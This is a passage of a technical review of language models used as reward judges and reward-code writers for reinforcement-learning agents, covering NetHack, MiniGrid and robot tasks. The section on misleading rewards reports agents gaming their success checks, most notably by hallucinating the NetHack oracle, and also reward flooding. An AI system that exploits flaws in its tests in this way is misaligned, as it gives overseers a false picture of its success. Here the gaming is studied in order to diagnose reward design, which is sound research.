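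Ovis2's order bias limits its accuracy. The first image should be the right choice in about half of the comparisons, but on the window task Ovis2 chose it in only 6%, so it could not have been right more than about 56% of the time. Its accuracy was close to that limit, and the published counts imply that it was right about 90% of the time when it did choose the first image. Because it chose the first image so rarely, the order-swapping check that Tu and colleagues use to discard contradictory answers would have removed at least 87% of the pairs, but most of the remaining labels would have been correct. On the drawer task, the same calculation implies that Ovis2 was right only about a third of the time when it chose the first image, so the check would have left a small set of mostly wrong labels.

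Order bias does less harm than its size suggests if the order of each pair is random. Similar pairs shown in opposite orders then tend to get opposite labels, which narrows the gap between the candidates' scores but doesn't reverse it. Labels that are 54.7% accurate give a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.19 in the right direction, compared with 1.10 at 75%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. A wrong label usually does the least harm on these pairs.

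Some apparent errors are disagreements about what progress means. As Müller and Kudenko point out, a robot may have lost its grip on a door that is nearly open, or have a firm grip on one that has barely moved. Their program always prefers the first, but a reasonable judge might prefer the second. A single camera view may also hide the difference in distance that determines the correct answer.

### Asking whether a single move achieved a subgoal

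Pignatelli and colleagues (2024) show a language model the screen before and after one move and ask whether the move achieved a subgoal, instead of asking it to compare two situations. Their method is called CALM (Credit Assignment with Language Models). The prompt explains the symbols on the screen and sets the task of winning the game. It either lists two subgoals, picking up the key and unlocking the door, or asks the model to propose its own. The model answers true or false for each subgoal, and an agent would receive a bonus for every "true".

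They tested only the judgements and didn't train an agent. A human annotator labelled 256 moves from the key-and-door game, balanced so that pickups, unlockings and other moves were about equally common, and found an achieved subgoal in 171 of them. The table gives the best F1 score in each setting. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's "true" answers that were right) with recall (the share of real achievements the model marked "true").

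| View of the game | Subgoals supplied | Subgoals proposed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full screen | 0.74 (Mixtral) | 0.82 (Llama-3 70B) |
| 9-by-9 area around the agent | 0.78 (Mixtral) | 0.83 (Llama-3 70B) |

Two thirds of the moves achieved a subgoal, so a judge that always answered "true" would have an F1 score of 0.80. No model beat that score with supplied subgoals, and the best scores with self-proposed subgoals were only slightly above it. Pignatelli and colleagues consider these results promising, but they compare them with a score of 0.33 for random answers.

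The balanced set also doesn't show how the judgements would work in a real episode, where almost no moves achieve anything. With the full screen and supplied subgoals, Llama-3 70B found half of the achievements and gave a false alarm on 3 of the 85 other moves. At those rates, an episode of 200 moves with two real achievements would produce roughly one correct bonus and seven false ones. With its own subgoals, the model found nearly all the achievements but gave false alarms on 66 of the 85 other moves, which would mean more than 150 false bonuses in the same episode.

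Pignatelli and colleagues acknowledge that the second figure is a somewhat unfair measure of the models. The models often proposed sensible subgoals, such as going to an object, that might not be on the annotator's list. Even so, CALM passes each answer straight to the agent, without the averaging that makes a trained score model more accurate than its labels.

### Measurements with stronger models

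Most of these models are weak by current standards. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, October 2026) tested several leading models as judges of robot videos, mainly to compare them with a reward model the team had trained at NVIDIA. The first two columns below use a benchmark from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Order of progress within successful episodes (correlation) | Ranking of attempts by quality (correlation) | Failure steps found |
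|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.997 | 0.823 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.993 | 0.642 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.986 | 0.633 | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.986 | 0.631 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.3% |

The scores in the first column are close to perfect, but this is the easiest test because a model can do well on a successful episode by assuming that later frames show more progress. Ranking separate attempts is harder. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.823 means that about 91% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82%.

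The last column comes from 40 episodes in which people labelled every half-second step as normal, suboptimal or a failure. GPT-6 Astra labelled none of the failure steps as failures. However, it detected bad actions almost as well as NVIDIA's model, and in one example it described a part falling without calling this a failure, so the problem may be partly what it counts as a failure. NVIDIA's model, which was trained on human labels of action quality, found 53.3% of the failure steps but also mislabelled about 11% of normal steps as failures.

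Newer models aren't always better judges. In January 2026, *RoboReward* reported on how accurately models rated the outcome of robot episodes from 1 to 5. GPT-5 was off by 0.811 points on average, and the smaller GPT-5 mini by 0.691. On the same benchmark in October, Leng and colleagues measured average errors of 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.882 for Claude Opus 5. The two studies may have used different prompts and numbers of video frames.

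In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested two Gemini 3.5 Flash models on LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The models read descriptions of what happened from a given moment on, so they judged outcomes rather than single states. When they compared two descriptions, they agreed with the game's reward 65–66% of the time. When they scored each description from 0 to 10, the scores put the pair in the right order only 55–57% of the time. The stronger model gave so many 0s and 9s that half of its pairs were ties.

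The low figures are partly due to how the game assigns reward. Both models agreed with the reward almost perfectly when one of the two landers had crashed, but only 62–66% of the time when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those time-outs, the lander was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. The goal in the prompt was to come to rest on the pad, which gave the models no reason to penalise the firing.

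Yu then added a requirement to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the weaker model correctly preferred a left landing to a right one in 98% of pairs. But in the first trial, every run crashed in every episode. A new agent nearly always crashes, so the model was almost always comparing two crashes, using descriptions that left out the lander's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground. Adding these details raised accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%, but accuracy on similar crashes stayed at 53%. High accuracy on well-chosen examples can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on the pairs that a new agent produces.

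Even high accuracy on the right pairs would not guarantee good training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studied reward models for training language models and found that accuracy at ranking outputs correlated at less than 0.4 with how much the trained model improved. In some settings the correlation was negative.

### Ranking states without predicting them

In another test in the 2024 paper, Klissarov and colleagues asked a language model to write out the next observation after a given action. It was right 65% of the time on web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. They don't name the model, so it may not be the one that judged progress. Still, it's surprising that a language model could rank the states of a game so well when predictions of the next observation were so poor.

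Language models judge progress better than they predict exact observations partly because exact prediction is much harder. The next observation in Wordle depends on a hidden word, so even a perfect player would often predict it wrongly, but four green letters are clearly better than one. NetHack involves chance, and its screens contain many details unrelated to progress. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict what the next state means while leaving out details such as item numbers, and an exact comparison would count such a prediction as wrong.

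This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also did poorly when it only had to choose between the true next observation and a random one. That choice requires knowing what an action does in a particular environment. Comparing two states doesn't require this knowledge, just as someone who can't drive can still see on a map which of two cars is closer to its destination.

Results from *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, January 2026) fit this explanation. The researchers gave 14 vision-language models a demonstration of a robot task and one image from another moment, and asked what percentage of the task was complete. GPT-5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true progress when the demonstration was a series of images, but only 0.56 when it was a written list of steps. A model given images can look for the frame that most resembles the new one, while a model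 given text has to work out what the scene would look like after each step, which is closer to simulation.

If this is right, the judgements should fail where the value of a state depends on consequences that aren't visible in it. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A box in a corner can't be moved again, even if it is one square from its target. A judge that looks only at distance would prefer this state to one where the box is further away but can still be moved.

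Prediction has also improved since 2024. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language models trained to predict the next observation in seven domains, including web pages, phone apps and software engineering. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) doesn't require a prediction of the full observation. It counts a prediction as correct if a second model can use it to pick the true next page over pages that other actions would have produced. This is close to what a judge of progress needs, since it keeps the differences that matter and ignores the rest of the page. Researchers could test the link directly by having one model both predict what follows each state and rank the same states by progress, then checking whether its ranking errors occur where its predictions fail.

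## Results against sparse reward and other language-model rewards

Accurate judgements are useful only if they lead to better agents. To test whether they do, researchers train one agent on a language model's preferences and another on the task's own reward, then compare how well the agents do. They have also compared preferences with other ways of getting reward from a language model, such as asking it for a numerical score or having it write a program that computes the reward.

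### Motif in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on five tasks in NetHack, where the player descends through a dungeon level by level. In the score task, the agent tries to maximize its game score, and it earns points fairly often. The other four have sparse rewards. In three of them, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the second, third or fourth level. In the last, it must find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, and each result is an average over ten runs.

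Some agents also received a novelty bonus from random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of another network, with fixed random weights, for each observation. The trained network's predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, so the prediction error can serve as a bonus for reaching them.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Game score | Motif's reward alone beat training on the score, and the two together did best. RND added little. |
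| Reach level 2 | Motif learned faster, but RND ended with a higher success rate. |
| Reach level 3 or 4 | Motif's reward alone brought significant progress, and adding the game's reward helped further. Agents with the game's reward alone or with RND never succeeded. |
| Find the oracle | Motif with the game's reward succeeded about 30% of the time. No other method made meaningful progress. |

The level-2 result suggests that a novelty bonus is enough when the goal is close. Motif also rewards fights and other events unrelated to stairs, which may have kept some agents from heading straight down. The oracle result is less impressive than it looks, because the agent usually hallucinated the oracle instead of travelling to it.

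An agent trained only on Motif's reward can outscore one trained only on the game score. The score-trained agent rushed down the dungeon because new levels and the gold on them earn points quickly, but deeper levels also have more dangerous monsters. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. An agent trained on both rewards went deeper with better fighting skills. Going deeper shortened its life, but it collected the most gold and points. Even a fairly dense reward can therefore leave a credit-assignment problem, because the benefit of getting stronger comes much later than the points for going downstairs.

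Motif divides its reward by how often a message has appeared, so part of its success could come from seeking varied messages, whatever their content. To check this, Klissarov and colleagues removed the language model's preferences by giving every message the same reward of 1. This version was not competitive with Motif, and neither were two other novelty methods, E3B and NovelD, even after the researchers tuned them.

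Performance also depended on the language model's size and prompt. On the level-3 task, success rose when Klissarov and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with the 13-billion and 70-billion versions. In the score task, a prompt with no hints about good play still produced a capable agent, but adding one sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs improved the agent significantly.

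### Numbers, similarity and code

In their 2024 paper, Klissarov and colleagues compared preferences with three other ways of getting reward from a language model. They used four domains:

- **MiniWob-Hard:** five difficult web tasks, including ticking boxes and playing tic-tac-toe.
- **Wordle:** the word game, with a list of 200 words.
- **NetHack:** the score task.
- **MetaWorld:** a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer, moves a ball into a goal or sweeps an object into a hole.

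The agents learned only from the language model's reward, and each result covers ten runs. Llama 3 evaluated text, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, evaluated images. Only the preference method produced a useful reward in all four domains.

The simplest alternative is to have the model rate the progress shown in a single observation from 0 to 5, and to give the agent that rating as its reward. This worked nearly as well as preferences on the web tasks, which are short and don't vary much, but far worse in NetHack. A likely reason is that without a second situation to compare, the model gives many different situations the same rating, as happened in Yu's LunarLander test.

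However, judging situations one at a time can also work well, as Zheng and colleagues found with their helpful-or-not labels in NetHack. Their prompt uses one label only for "extremely helpful" messages and the other for unhelpful, neutral or lukewarm ones. This standard is clear, whereas the 0-to-5 scale doesn't define what a 3 means. The network they trained on these labels probably helped too. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that preferences are more complex to collect than direct judgements, so a simpler method that performs as well would be attractive.

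Another alternative uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text or image, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. If $e(o)$ is the embedding of the observation and $e(g)$ that of a written goal, the reward is their cosine similarity:

$$r(o) = \frac{e(o)\cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(o)\rVert\,\lVert e(g)\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Using it as the reward was the least successful method, probably because similarity is a poor measure of progress. "The agent has the key" and "the agent does not have the key" share nearly all their words. "The door opens" has little in common with "reach the goal", even if the agent has to open the door first. The test was also limited, because Klissarov and colleagues took the embeddings from a small sentence encoder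 and from CLIP, an older image-and-text model.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another survey, describes two refinements. RoboCLIP compares the goal with a video of the agent's behaviour instead of a single observation. MineCLIP, built for the game Minecraft, estimates the probability $P_G$ that a video matches the goal rather than other descriptions, and pays

$$R = \max\left(P_G - \tfrac{1}{N_T},\,0\right)$$

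where $N_T$ is the number of descriptions. With 20 descriptions, guessing would give the goal a probability of 5%, so a video with a 4% match earns nothing and one with a 30% match earns 0.25. The subtraction removes weak matches, but the reward still measures resemblance to the goal.

In the last method, the language model writes a program that computes the reward. The program needs named features, such as the position of the robot's hand or the object the agent is carrying, and the method's performance depended heavily on whether the domain supplied them. Better instructions might also have helped, since the prompts for the three text domains don't mention a reward, only code that "will help make progress towards the goal".

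### What code needs to match preferences

Klissarov and colleagues examined rewards written as code more closely in MetaWorld, varying the language model, the features available to the program, and how much extra help the model received.

| Source of the reward | Input | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | Images | None | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Images | Expert demonstration | 79% |
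| Code by Llama 3 70B | Robot measurements | None | 0% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | Robot measurements | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Robot measurements | None | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Robot measurements | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
| Preferences from PaliGemma | Images | None | 72% |

The three best results have standard errors of 6 to 8 points, so they are too close to rank. Code reached this level only with both a strong model and expert help, while preferences from a much smaller model reached it without either.

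The 72% is hard to reconcile with the 15% success rate that the same paper reports for PaliGemma's preferences on the sweeping task. If the 72% were an average over the three MetaWorld tasks, the other two would have to average about 100%. The figure may instead come from a fine-tuned model or a different selection of tasks. Klissarov and colleagues did fine-tune PaliGemma for the sweeping task on images captioned by GPT-4o, and about 100 images were enough for a significant gain.

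Klissarov and colleagues also compared preferences with human-designed rewards. Preferences averaged 89.93 across the domains, and human-designed rewards averaged 86.3. The MetaWorld comparison uses the fine-tuned model, so the preferences there benefited indirectly from GPT-4o. The average also seems to combine success rates with a rescaled NetHack score, so the 3.6-point gap is hard to interpret. They present the comparison as context and don't argue that language models design better rewards than people, since an expert could always write the same knowledge into a reward by hand.

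A language model could also choose the actions itself instead of supplying rewards. When GPT-4o did this, with worked examples and rounds of self-criticism, it matched the preference-trained agents on the web tasks but did poorly in most of the other domains. GPT-4o is more than two years old, so this result may not hold for current models.

### Code rewards in MiniGrid

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind RL-VLM-F) reports the most detailed recent results on DoorKey. It tests rewards written as code rather than preferences, so it provides a baseline for preference-based rewards but doesn't show how well they would perform.

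Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads a description of the task and writes a Python function that adjusts the sparse reward at every step. The function can use features such as the agent's position and the object it carries. It can also store information during an episode, for example to give a bonus for the key only once.

In the one-shot version, the agent trains on the first function that runs without errors. In the refined version, a test agent first trains for 500 episodes. The language model then receives its own code, the test results and warnings about likely faults, and writes a new function. After up to three such tests, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

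The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes, with ten runs for each entry.

| Task | Sparse reward | One-shot code | Refined code | Hand-written reward | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
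| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On DoorKey 8×8, refined code raised the success rate from near zero to near 100%, but a hand-written reward did just as well. Refined code had a large advantage over the hand-written reward only on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key in one room to reach an object locked in another.

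Sparse reward gave the best average on LavaGap and FourRooms. FourRooms has no key or door, only a goal to find, so there is no obvious intermediate event to reward. BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6 were too hard under every reward. On DoorKey 5×5, sparse reward was already enough, and one-shot code made the average worse.

The RND column understates what a novelty bonus can do, because it uses the same bonus size for every task. With a bonus one tenth as large, RND solved DoorKey 5×5 in every run, but it did not solve DoorKey 8×8 with any of the three bonus sizes that Wang and colleagues tried.

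### Reward flooding

One-shot code often failed because of what Wang and colleagues call *reward flooding*, where small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. In DoorKey 8×8, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every move forward, so fifty moves earned as much as the largest possible reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Direct reward causes the same problem when an agent can earn more by standing at an open door than by finishing.

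Another reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. The test agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. In later revisions, the language model removed the reward for holding the key, raised the reward for opening the door, and added a penalty for standing still too long. An agent trained on the final version succeeded 99% of the time.

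The models' other common mistake was misunderstanding the environment, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. They stopped making this mistake when Wang and colleagues gave them a complete description of the actions and features.

The refinement program warns of flooding when the average reward exceeds 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeed. This rule misfired on two simulated running robots that Wang and colleagues also tested. Their tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On one of these tasks, an agent trained for the same total number of episodes on the environment's own reward scored 882, compared with 525 for refined code, and fixing the rule didn't close the gap.

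### How much of the gain comes from refinement

The refined version used up to 4,500 episodes in total, while the others used 3,000. The extra training doesn't explain its success, because sparse reward with 4,500 episodes reached only 4.7% on DoorKey 8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. Refined code's advantage over sparse reward on these two tasks remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

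Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the feedback. When the language model received only the test results and a request for a better function, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey 8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring a fixed list of common mistakes, but not the warnings about the particular function, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from general advice that the model could have received at the start.

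In a direct test of this, three models received the full description and the list of mistakes before the first attempt. Each row below compares the first function with a refined version of it over ten pairs of runs.

| Model | Task | First function | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
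| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction. Refinement may still help in some cases, but most of the gain on DoorKey comes from a good prompt and a stronger model.

Choosing among several functions also works well. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write three functions with the original prompt, tested each briefly and kept the best, which raised success on DoorKey 8×8 from 58.3% to 92.3%. Selection helps because results depend mainly on which function the model writes. Across agents trained on all 25 combinations of five functions and five random seeds, the choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%.

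### Lists of subgoals

A language model can also provide a list of steps, with a reward for completing each one. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024), in *Words as Beacons*, used this approach in six MiniGrid environments. The model sees the whole grid at the start of an episode and lists subgoals such as going to the key. On completing one, the agent receives

$$0.2\left(1 - \frac{t_g}{t_{\max}}\right)$$

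where $t_g$ is the number of steps the subgoal took and $t_{\max}$ is the step limit for the episode. The agent also sees the current subgoal as part of its observation.

One experiment separated the effect of showing agents subgoals from the effect of rewarding them for reaching those subgoals, a distinction that matters for any method that rewards intermediate events. Agents that saw the subgoals but received no reward for them failed to learn the harder tasks, while agents that received the rewards without seeing the subgoals learned about as well as agents with both. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, and the trained agent didn't need a language model to tell it what to do next.

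Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues report that their agents needed 30 to 200 times fewer training steps than earlier methods in which a second network learns to propose goals. But they didn't query the language model during most of this training. They first collected its subgoals for 1,000 grids per environment and measured how often these were wrong. For the main experiments, they used correct subgoals with simulated errors at the measured rate. This saves much computation, but it requires a program or person to supply the correct subgoals and a way to detect when the agent has completed one. The earlier methods used neither. Preferences don't need a separate detector, because the network trained on them can score any observation.

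The accuracy of the subgoal lists varied widely. Judged by the objects it named, Llama 3 produced a fully correct list for 963 of 1,000 grids in one KeyCorridor environment, but for none in one of the obstructed mazes. Yet in the largest KeyCorridor environment, agents learned fastest with errors modelled on DeepSeek's coding model, the least accurate of the three tested. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that its wrong subgoals were often closer to the agent than the correct ones, so the agent earned its first rewards sooner. If so, a reward can speed up learning partly because it is easy to reach, even when it marks the wrong object.

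### Combining code with preferences

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) adds the two kinds of reward together. Code covers the parts of a task that are easy to specify, and a network trained on a vision-language model's preferences covers the rest. It limits each reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that neither can dominate the other.

CoRe also uses the preferences to choose the code, keeping the program that agrees with the most preference labels. Earlier systems train an agent on each candidate program and keep the one whose agent completes the task most often. In a hammering task, this can favour a program that teaches the robot to hit the nail with the handle. CoRe's method also takes less compute, because it can test a new program against the stored labels without training another agent.

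For the learned part, the model compares short videos and estimates how much of the task is complete in each frame. Training uses these estimates to spread the reward within a video, which addresses the small credit-assignment problem created when one label covers a whole segment.

Ni and colleagues tested CoRe on ten simulated tasks with rigid objects, cloth, rope and water. They compared it with CLIP similarity, two systems that write code, three that learn from preferences or ratings, and the environment's own sparse and dense rewards. All methods used the same learning algorithm and settings, though some of the learned-reward methods began with a separate exploration phase. They report that CoRe outperformed the existing language-model methods. On five tasks it matched or exceeded what they call human performance, which presumably means the performance of an agent trained on the human-designed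 dense reward.

This is one of the broadest direct comparisons so far, but it doesn't settle whether code or preferences are better. CoRe differs from RL-VLM-F, for example, in using code, videos and estimates for each frame, so its advantage could come from any of these differences. The results are also averages over only three runs.

### Runs, agents and costs

Three runs can be far too few when results are nearly all or nothing. For one-shot code on DoorKey 8×8, the standard deviation between runs was 47.3 points, so the standard error of an average is about 15 points with ten runs and 27 with three. Refined code on KeyCorridor succeeded 86.7% of the time over ten runs, but with the same method, a new set of three runs averaged 71% and a new set of five averaged 55%.

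The sizes of the studies' gains are also hard to compare because the studies use different kinds of agent. The NetHack and MiniGrid agents mostly discard their experience soon after learning from it, while the robot agents in CoRe and VLM-PBRS reuse theirs and so need faster credit assignment less.

Researchers usually base claims about learning speed only on the steps an agent takes in its final training run. For Motif, this leaves out the steps taken by the ten score-trained agents that supplied the observations. Those agents took 10 billion steps in total, five times as many as each Motif agent. Zheng and colleagues later avoided this extra training by labelling the agent's own experience.

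The count also excludes labelling. At the rate given on Motif's code page, 500,000 labels take about 360 GPU-hours. The agent trains at about 20,000 steps per second on one GPU, so its two billion steps take about 28 hours. Labelling therefore needs roughly 13 times as much GPU time as training one agent, although the hardware may differ. But the labels can be reused, and with ten runs on each of the five tasks, labelling would account for about a fifth of the total GPU time.

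Reward code is much cheaper to produce. Each function takes one to four requests, and Wang and colleagues estimate that all the requests in their three-model comparison cost $9.49. In their plot of learning speed, refined code reached 80% success sooner than the hand-written reward in both DoorKey grids. But the plot leaves out the test episodes, up to 1,500 per function, and counting them might erase that advantage.

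None of these studies compares preferences, code and a hand-written reward on DoorKey with the same agent. The MiniGrid experiment tested preferences only against sparse reward, so it's unclear whether preferences would do any better there than two hand-written bonuses.

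## How progress rewards mislead the agent

A success rate measures how often an agent passed the environment's test, but not how it passed. On Motif's hardest NetHack task, the agent passed mostly by exploiting a flaw in the test. In other experiments, agents failed because the language model's scores didn't fit the situations the agents reached, or because the scores didn't account for earlier events.

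### Hallucinating the oracle

In the oracle task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for standing near the oracle. The program that pays the reward checks only whether a nearby character looks like the oracle. When Klissarov and colleagues inspected the behaviour behind Motif's 30% success rate, they found that the agent almost never went past the first level. It had learned a different routine:

1. It survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
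2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse. While it hallucinates, other monsters look like characters from elsewhere in the game, such as a yeti.
3. It finds another monster and avoids attacking it, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If it lives long enough, the monster eventually looks like the oracle, and the program declares the task complete.

Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. An agent trained only on the task reward never received the 50, so it had nothing to learn from. An agent trained only on the language model's reward learned to fight and stay alive, but had no particular incentive to see the oracle. With both rewards, the agent had the skills to carry out the trick and a reason to use them. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own lead to unwanted behaviour when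 added together.

The flaw was in the task reward, although the name suggests that both rewards were at fault. An agent earns the full 50 for hallucinating the oracle, and the agent without Motif was too weak to discover this. Agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also found the oracle much more consistently than those trained with smaller versions. If the agents trained with the larger model were mostly hallucinating too, a better judge made them better at exploiting the flaw. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping reward gives the agent something new to exploit, but here the added reward helped the agent exploit the task reward.

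Potential-based shaping would not have prevented this. If hallucinating is the best way to earn the task reward, it remains the best way after shaping.

Klissarov and colleagues then corrected the test so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on Motif's reward combined with the task reward still found the oracle, though less often, while agents trained on Motif's reward alone did only slightly better than the baselines. Motif therefore also helps with the intended task, but the 30% overstates how much. The correction was easy once someone had watched the agent play and understood the trick. In a less familiar environment, people might see a high success rate and not check how the agent achieved it.

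A language model's reward can also counteract a flaw in the task reward. NetHack players start with a pet, and killing it can earn them more points, partly because the pet kills monsters that they would otherwise have scored for. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained only on Motif's reward did so 33.4% of the time, although this figure varied a lot between runs.

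### Rewording the prompt

Klissarov and colleagues also trained agents on the original oracle task with a slightly different prompt. In it, they called the two texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the model which was more likely to show improvement, and told it to comment on its uncertainty. With this prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle.

Neither prompt mentions the oracle or hallucination, so nobody could have predicted the difference by reading them. The wording changes some of the labels, which changes the scores and therefore the skills the agent learns first. The agent may then keep whichever solution it finds first. In the score task, the same change of prompt made no significant difference. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that wording matters less when there are many ways to do well, but they compared only two prompts, too few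 to show how often a harmless-looking change would alter an agent's behaviour.

Deliberate changes to the prompt have more predictable effects. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about good play, asking for gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, asking for combat led to 150% more kills, and asking for descents led to 17% more descents. But the combat prompt didn't exclude pets, and it also raised the score of the message "Really attack the little dog?".

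### Labels that go out of date

If a reward model's training data contains no open doors, the model's score for an open door depends on how it extrapolates. An agent's reward may therefore fall when it opens the door.

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues replaced Motif's count term with a prompt against repetitive sequences. The method worked with labels collected during training, but performance collapsed with labels collected beforehand. They think those labels failed because the agent's policy changed so often.

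The original Motif also used old labels and did well, so they can't be the whole explanation. Its count term probably protected it, because it leaves an agent little to gain from triggering an overrated message repeatedly. Without that term, the agent can keep returning to the same overrated situation, and a fixed reward model never receives a label that corrects the mistake. Labelling during training would help because the more often the agent returns, the more examples of that situation the language model labels.

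Zheng and colleagues call their system for labelling during training ONI. It sends the agent's newest messages to the language model first, and it has three variants:

| Variant | Question for the language model | Reward before the count correction |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Is this message helpful? | The stored label, or 0 if the message has no label yet |
| Classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 if a trained network gives "helpful" a probability above 50%, otherwise 0 |
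| Ranking | Which of these two messages shows more progress? | A Bradley–Terry score, rescaled as training goes on and set to 0 if it is below average |

Over five runs per task, the classification variant matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the third and fourth levels. It did somewhat worse on the oracle task, but hallucinations still counted as successes there, so the lower result isn't clearly a disadvantage. The retrieval variant was often close behind. When agents learned from the language model's reward alone, the classification variant beat Motif on three of the four measures, which were experience, depth, gold and the number of locations explored. Using four GPUs for labelling instead of one produced many more labels but no significant improvement.

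These results don't show that out-of-date labels were harming Motif, because the two systems performed about equally well. All three variants also keep the count term, so they don't repeat the test in which fixed labels failed. The retrieval and classification variants never label the same message twice, so a wrong label stays in the data even though labelling continues during training.

One of Zheng and colleagues' baselines uses no language model. It rewards each message by how similar its words are to a written goal, using stored word vectors. With the count term, this baseline matched or came close to Motif and ONI. Without the count term, its success rate was zero on all three tasks they tried. Counting repeated messages may therefore matter more in early NetHack than the quality of the language model's judgements. Counting isn't enough alone, though, since Motif did poorly when every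 message had the same reward.

The baseline failed when the goal was more complicated. Zheng and colleagues gave it two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. ONI's agents followed the goals, but the baseline's agents behaved almost identically because the two descriptions contain much the same words.

### Rewards that depend on history

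A score based on a single observation can't distinguish the first time an agent picks up a key from the tenth. If that score is used directly as the reward, the agent receives a reward for every pickup, unless something like Motif's counts reduces the reward for repeats.

Instead of using counts, Klissarov and colleagues showed the language model two sequences of observations. The model can then distinguish an agent that repeatedly picks up and drops a key from one that carries it to the door. When they restricted the reward to the current observation, the results were about as poor as with fixed labels.

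A loop longer than the sequence may look like steady progress, a problem that counts don't have. The agent also needs some memory of its own. Otherwise, picking up the key looks the same to it each time, even though the reward is different. Zheng and colleagues' NetHack agents use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

A judge given a whole sequence may still ignore the order of events. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained image-and-text models to score how well an agent's behaviour matched a written instruction. They then mismatched the pairs by reversing the frames, swapping two steps, leaving out a step, or adding "do not" to the instruction. The models still gave these pairs high scores, even though they had been trained with similar pairs as negative examples. These models compare embeddings, so a language model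 that reasons about two written sequences may do better.

Longer inputs could also let the judge recognise novelty. Klissarov and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, 500 video frames of an agent exploring the bottom-left room of a maze, followed by a single frame from another episode. The model correctly identified the top-right part of the second episode as new. They suggest turning such answers into a reward for exploration, but didn't train an agent on them.

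### Tasks the judge does not understand

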